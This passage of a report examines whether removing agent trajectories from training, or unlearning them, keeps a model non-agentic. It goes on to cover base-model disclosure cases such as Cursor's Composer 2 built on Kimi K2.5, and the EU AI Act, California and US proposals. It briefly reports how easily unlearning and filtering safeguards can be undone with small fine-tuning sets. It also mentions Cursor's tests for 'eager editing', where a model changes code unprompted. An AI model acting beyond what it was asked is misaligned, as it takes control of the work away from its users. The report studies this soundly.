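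The strongest results come from acting during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of a corpus and then, after every 50 normal training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results at about a billion parameters:

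| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pre-training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

The last method was about 20 times as durable as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But only the developer of a base model can use it. And 2 million tokens is still very little text, about as much as 25 of the trajectories that Yang and colleagues used to fine-tune Kimi-Dev.

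Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens. The difference is probably largely due to what the two teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model picks up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, each of which a model has to learn separately.

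### Unlearning an agent skill

The closest work on agents tries to preserve tool use, the skill that Fennel wants to remove. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent can look up facts it has been made to forget. Its method trains the agent not to search for those facts while keeping its tool use otherwise intact.

To remove tool use itself, Fennel would use agent trajectories as the forget set, and mathematics and conversation as the text to preserve. But much of what an agent writes in a trajectory is reasoning and code, so raising the loss on that text could damage the abilities Fennel sells. RMU might do less damage, because the model could learn to break down only when the prompt looks like an agent transcript. This would only suppress tool use, and anyone with the weights and a few dozen trajectories could probably restore it. Suppression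 might be enough if Fennel offered the model only through a website, because customers couldn't retrain it.

If Fennel used unlearning, its statement that its model is not agent-trained would also become false on the narrowest reading, because Fennel's own training would then include agent trajectories, even though the aim was to make them less likely. The statement would still be false on the lineage reading, because unlearning doesn't change how the base was made.

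### How far the biology result carries over

Agent data is easier to filter than biology data in one respect. Trajectories have an obvious structure of calls and replies, and developers add almost all of them to a corpus deliberately. A filter could probably catch most of them with fewer mistakes than a filter that uses a list of biological terms.

Ignorance of agent skills is unlikely to last as long as ignorance of dangerous biology. Dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, each found in few documents. Agent skill relies more on a small number of patterns that recur in every trajectory, such as writing a valid call, reading the reply and trying again after an error. A model can learn a pattern from a hundred examples, but it can't learn a hundred thousand facts from them. So the quick recovery that Glarou and Jaggi measured is probably a better guide to agent skill than the slow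 recovery in *Deep Ignorance*.

Data for retraining a model as an agent is also easier to get than biology data, because agent trajectories are available for free. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good biology data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also does not prevent a model from using what it reads in the prompt. The filtered biology models answered well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a model that has never seen a trajectory can read a tool's instructions in its prompt, where the software around an agent normally puts them.

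The tendency to act without being asked may be even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Acting unprompted looks more like a propensity than knowledge. But their evidence concerns toxic text and harmful requests, and nobody seems to have tested tool use.

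### Is it pointless to leave out trajectories?

One objection to all of this is that ordinary data already teaches the component skills of an agent. Code teaches a model to write commands, manuals explain what the commands do, and planning documents show how to divide up a task. Models can also learn from scattered examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Forum posts with pasted terminal sessions could teach agent behavior in the same way. Using an earlier checkpoint doesn't avoid this. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a smaller model saved before annealing, had already trained on large amounts of mathematics and code.

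Also removing mathematics, code and reasoning traces from the training data would make the model much less useful for most purposes. Ettinger and colleagues tried this in a version of Olmo 3's mid-training, replacing the removed data with more web text, questions and instructions. The average mathematics score fell from 57.3 to 27.5 and the code score from 31.2 to 11.9. A developer who wants a model that reasons well therefore has to keep this data and accept that the model could learn to use tools.

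The objection is right that leaving out trajectories can't guarantee a model without agent skill, but including them still helps. NVIDIA's base model trained without trajectories became a good agent after enough SFT, and the one trained with them became a better agent, so a model that already has the component skills still benefits from examples that combine them.

Leaving out trajectories therefore mainly changes how much more training a reasoning model needs to become an agent. Kimi-Dev's results suggest that earlier training can greatly reduce that amount, though practice on code accounts for part of the reduction. A company building an agent can pay for the extra training, but a customer is less likely to turn a mathematics assistant into a capable agent if doing so takes more than an afternoon of fine-tuning.

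## What do developers disclose about the bases they build on, and what must they disclose?

To find out whether Fennel's model inherited agent training, a customer needs Fennel to name its base and the base's maker to describe the training data. Some developers name their bases freely, but at least one did so only after an outsider had identified it. European and Californian laws require parts of both disclosures, but neither clearly requires anyone to report agent trajectories.

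### How Cursor's base became known

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its AI coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, a successor to Moonshot's Kimi K2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy and finding the model's identifier in an outgoing request.

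Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. By March 21, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) carried a statement from Cursor employee Lee Robinson. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, and Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies. Without the stray identifier, outsiders would have found it much harder to identify the base, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only through its own product and they can't compare its weights with Kimi's.

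Cursor was more open in its technical paper. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any given token. Cursor chose it after testing how well candidate bases predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they kept track of changing state. It also considered how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained the model further:

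1. It continued pre-training on a large data mix made up mostly of code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, of 256,000.
2. It ran a short round of SFT on coding tasks.
3. It ran RL on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with tools equivalent to those in the product.

Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3% on CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor also tests for what it calls eager editing by asking the model questions it should answer without changing any code. This is close to a test of the tendency to act unprompted, which none of the mid-training studies measured.

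In the main text of its report, Cursor says almost nothing about how Moonshot trained K2.5. It says that the base models it considered were trained on a lot of code, but doesn't mention agent data. This matters little to Cursor's customers, who are buying an agent that Cursor trained with RL, but anyone who wants to know how much of the agent training came from Moonshot would need to get that information from Moonshot.

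It isn't clear which K2.5 checkpoint Cursor used to train Composer 2. Cursor calls K2.5 its base model and lists a score of 65.1% for it on SWE-bench Multilingual. Models without post-training usually fail in an agent harness, so that score almost certainly belongs to the finished K2.5. If Cursor started from the finished model, Composer 2 inherited Moonshot's agent post-training as well as any agent training already in the base.

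Second-hand accounts don't settle what data Composer 2 was mid-trained on. Singhal and colleagues count it among the models mid-trained on "agentic, long-context data", while Cursor describes a mix dominated by code and doesn't mention trajectories. Cursor released Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5, in May 2026, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

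### Yandex and Prime Intellect

Yandex discloses in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that its earlier model, the proprietary Alice AI LLM introduced in October 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. Yandex continued pre-training it on several trillion tokens, with an emphasis on Russian.

Yandex probably built "Alice AI LLM 235B Base" from a model that had already been post-trained, because the download it links to is named Qwen3-235B-A22B, without "Base". A developer who built on a model labeled "Base" in this way could inherit another company's SFT and RL, even though the checkpoint had just been through trillions of tokens of ordinary next-token training.

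Yandex trained its next model from random weights, in a project that took about six months. This ruled out any inheritance through the weights, but Yandex still added its own agent trajectories before post-training. It knows what these trajectories are, unlike any it might have inherited, and has described how it made them.

Prime Intellect, an American company, built its INTELLECT-3 model on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. That name identifies a particular checkpoint, and Zhipu has reported putting synthetic trajectories into the GLM-4.5 bases. Prime Intellect's customers can therefore learn about this training from the name of the base, even if Prime Intellect knows nothing about Zhipu's data.

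### Does anyone make Fennel's claim?

None of these three companies denies that its model is agent-trained. They have no reason to, since Cursor sells an agent and Yandex presents its agent data as an improvement.

LawZero is a more likely candidate. It is working on Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed as a non-agentic alternative to today's models. When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, he reportedly said it would start from open-source models. Like Fennel, LawZero could then have a base whose agent training it didn't do and may not be able to check.

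Bengio uses "non-agentic" to describe how the finished system behaves, so LawZero could use the term without claiming anything about the history of its base. A claim about the system's whole training history would require a base whose history is known, such as Olmo 3. The design doesn't need that stronger claim unless agent trajectories in the base's training data turn out to leave behind a tendency to pursue goals.

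### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) proposes an indicative test based on computing. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

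C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original),

where C is the amount of computing used for training. The Commission reasons that such a large modification will probably change what the model can do.

Composer 2 seems to pass this test easily. eWeek reports that the base accounts for about a quarter of the final model's compute, so Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much as the original, or about nine times the threshold. The Decoder reports the same fraction as a share of pre-training rather than of all compute, which would still put Cursor well above the threshold. For Composer 2.5, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share at 85%, almost six times the original compute. Cursor is therefore probably a provider under the guidelines, as long as a model specialized in coding still counts as general-purpose.

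Fennel would fall far short of the one-third threshold. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on about 28.5 trillion tokens before post-training, so a third is about 9.5 trillion. If Fennel trained it on another 100 billion tokens, as much as NVIDIA's full SFT, it would reach only about 1% of that. RL uses more computing per token than SFT because the model must also generate its attempts, but Fennel would need a very large amount of RL to close the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

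When a modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission's test uses a fixed figure instead. This is 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, and 10²³ for other models. The threshold for those other models is then a third of 10²³, which a modifier of a model with 32 billion active parameters would cross after about 174 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. If the modifier knew that the original had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 did, the threshold would be about 5.2 trillion. Downstream developers can therefore have legal duties they would otherwise not have if a model's maker keeps its token count secret.

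Even a modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes. As a provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it used to train Composer 2, but not of the data Moonshot used for K2.5. It would also have to name the model it modified and link to that model's summary if there is one. Composer 2's launch announcement left out this information.

A developer like Fennel could become responsible for the whole model in one unusual case. If the base's maker clearly excludes the EU from its release and Fennel still sells a product containing the model there, the Commission treats Fennel as the model's provider. Fennel would then have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen.

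### What the EU summary asks about synthetic data

The provider of a base model has broader duties. Every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the provider is based outside the EU or releases the model under an open-source license. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. The summary must cover every stage from pre-training to post-training, so a provider can't leave data out by calling the stage mid-training.

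The format comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Suppose the maker of Fennel's base trained it on 15 trillion tokens, including the 20 billion tokens of agent trajectories, which it generated with another company's model. It could fill in the relevant parts of the template like this:

| Template question | Possible answer |
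|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| What types of content? | Web pages, books, scientific papers, source code |
| Did you create synthetic data to train the model? | Yes |
| What kind of data is it? | Text |
| Which models on the market generated it? | The name of the teacher model |
| Additional comments (optional) | None |

Readers of these answers would learn that the base was trained on another model's output, but not that the output consisted of agent trajectories. The same answers would fit a base trained on synthetic mathematics problems. The template also doesn't require the proportions of different kinds of data, which the Commission left out to protect trade secrets. It offers only three very broad ranges for reporting the total amount of text.

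Naming the teacher could still be useful, because an honest answer would reveal distillation, which tracing a model's checkpoints can't. If the teacher is a model sold mainly as a coding agent, a reader has some reason to suspect that the base was trained on agent trajectories. But developers with more to reveal may be less willing to answer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models. A company that had done this would probably not want to name the teacher in a public form.

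Some agent data could also end up in other parts of the template:

- **Public datasets.** A maker has to identify a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. If the maker used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 150 billion tokens. A public dataset as large as NVIDIA's whole collection of 39.4 billion trajectory tokens would fall well below it and need only a general description.
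- **User data.** A company that trains on its customers' agent sessions has to say so and describe the product they came from. If the product is a coding agent, this would be quite a strong clue.
- **Other sources.** Recordings of paid workers using a computer would probably belong here, and the maker would have to describe them in words. DeepSeek's computer-use trajectories for V4.1-Flash might fall under this heading if people produced them.

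The template therefore tends to reveal more about trajectories recorded from people than about synthetic ones, which are far more common in the published mid-training recipes. The definition of synthetic data is also open to argument, because the Commission excludes existing data that a model has only cleaned or enriched. A developer could perhaps describe real pull requests with rewritten commit messages as enriched data, but would find it hard to describe a wholly invented conversation with a simulated tool that way.

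Summaries for models released before August 2, 2025, which include Qwen3 and Kimi K2, aren't due until August 2, 2027. The makers of these models may also leave gaps, with a justification, if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

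A separate duty under the Act might help Fennel more. Providers normally have to give technical documentation, including the type and origin of the training data, to companies that build their models into products. A downstream developer could use this to press for an answer about trajectories. But the Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, including many of the bases a small company would choose.

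That exemption depends on the license. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify as open-source if companies above a certain number of users need an additional license. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Makers that tighten their terms this way could lose the exemption and have to give their European customers more documentation.

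### California

AB 2013, one of two relevant California laws, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The law applies to much smaller changes than the EU guidelines do. A company counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning that materially changes what the system can do or how well it performs. Fennel turned a raw base into a mathematics assistant, so it would almost certainly have to publish some documentation.

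The law is less clear on what Fennel would have to publish about the base. The duty concerns data that the developer used to train the system, which most naturally means Fennel's own proofs, conversations and mathematics problems. The law also calls for a high-level summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which arguably include the base's data, since the system wouldn't exist without it. But Fennel can't summarize datasets it has never seen, so the narrower reading seems more workable.

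The maker of the base did use the trajectories. AB 2013 requires it to describe the types of data in its datasets and to state whether it used synthetic data generation. Explaining what the synthetic data was for is optional. A maker could probably comply by listing text and code and confirming that some of it was synthetic. These rules are the closest either jurisdiction comes to requiring disclosure of what the data contains. A conscientious maker would mention trajectories here, but the law doesn't specifically mention them.

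SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, so the computing used to train a base model counts toward a downstream developer's total. If the base model's developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company added 2 × 10²⁵, the second company would have a frontier model, although it did less than a fifth of the training. Under the EU's one-third test, the same company would be an ordinary modifier, because the computing it added was only 22% of the original amount.

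Composer 2 probably falls below California's threshold. Training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if training K2.5 took twice as many and accounted for only a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold.

SB 53 wouldn't reveal much about trajectories in any case. Developers of frontier models have to publish basic information such as intended uses and restrictions, and the largest also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer might mention inherited agent training in such an assessment if it thought the training made the model more dangerous. But the law doesn't require a list of training data, so the developer could instead test the finished model's abilities without saying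 where they came from.

### License terms

A license can also require a developer to name its base. Kimi K2's license is a modified version of the permissive MIT license. Under the modification, a company must prominently display "Kimi K2" in the interface of any commercial product that uses Kimi K2 or a model derived from it, if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

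A clause like this could easily apply to a company of Cursor's size. Whether Cursor had to show its users a notice for K2.5 would depend on that model's license and on the terms of the partnership Moonshot mentioned, which may have replaced the public license. A small company like Fennel would be below both limits and wouldn't have to display anything.

Standard open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require even less. A developer who passes on the weights has to keep the copyright and license notices, which usually identify the original maker. Offering the model only through a website doesn't pass on the weights, so in that case the developer generally doesn't have to name the base. None of these terms requires developers to describe the base's data.

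### American proposals

In April 2026, two US House committees asked Anysphere, which develops Cursor, and the rental platform Airbnb about their use of Chinese models and why they chose them (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In their November report, the committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026).

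Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including a standard for where companies get their models and an "AI bill of materials". A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For a language model, it could just name the base model or also list the datasets used in every training stage, and only the longer version would help someone looking for agent trajectories in the training data.

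The Trump administration is considering a simpler rule that would require companies to state on their websites if they use Chinese models. When Reuters reported the plan in November (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Jerusalem Post), it was unclear whether it would lead to a formal regulation. The rule would reveal more bases, but disclosure would depend on a base's country of origin instead of its training. A company would have to disclose that it used Kimi K2's base, which was probably trained on little or no agent data, but not that it used an American base trained on 50 billion tokens of agent trajectories.
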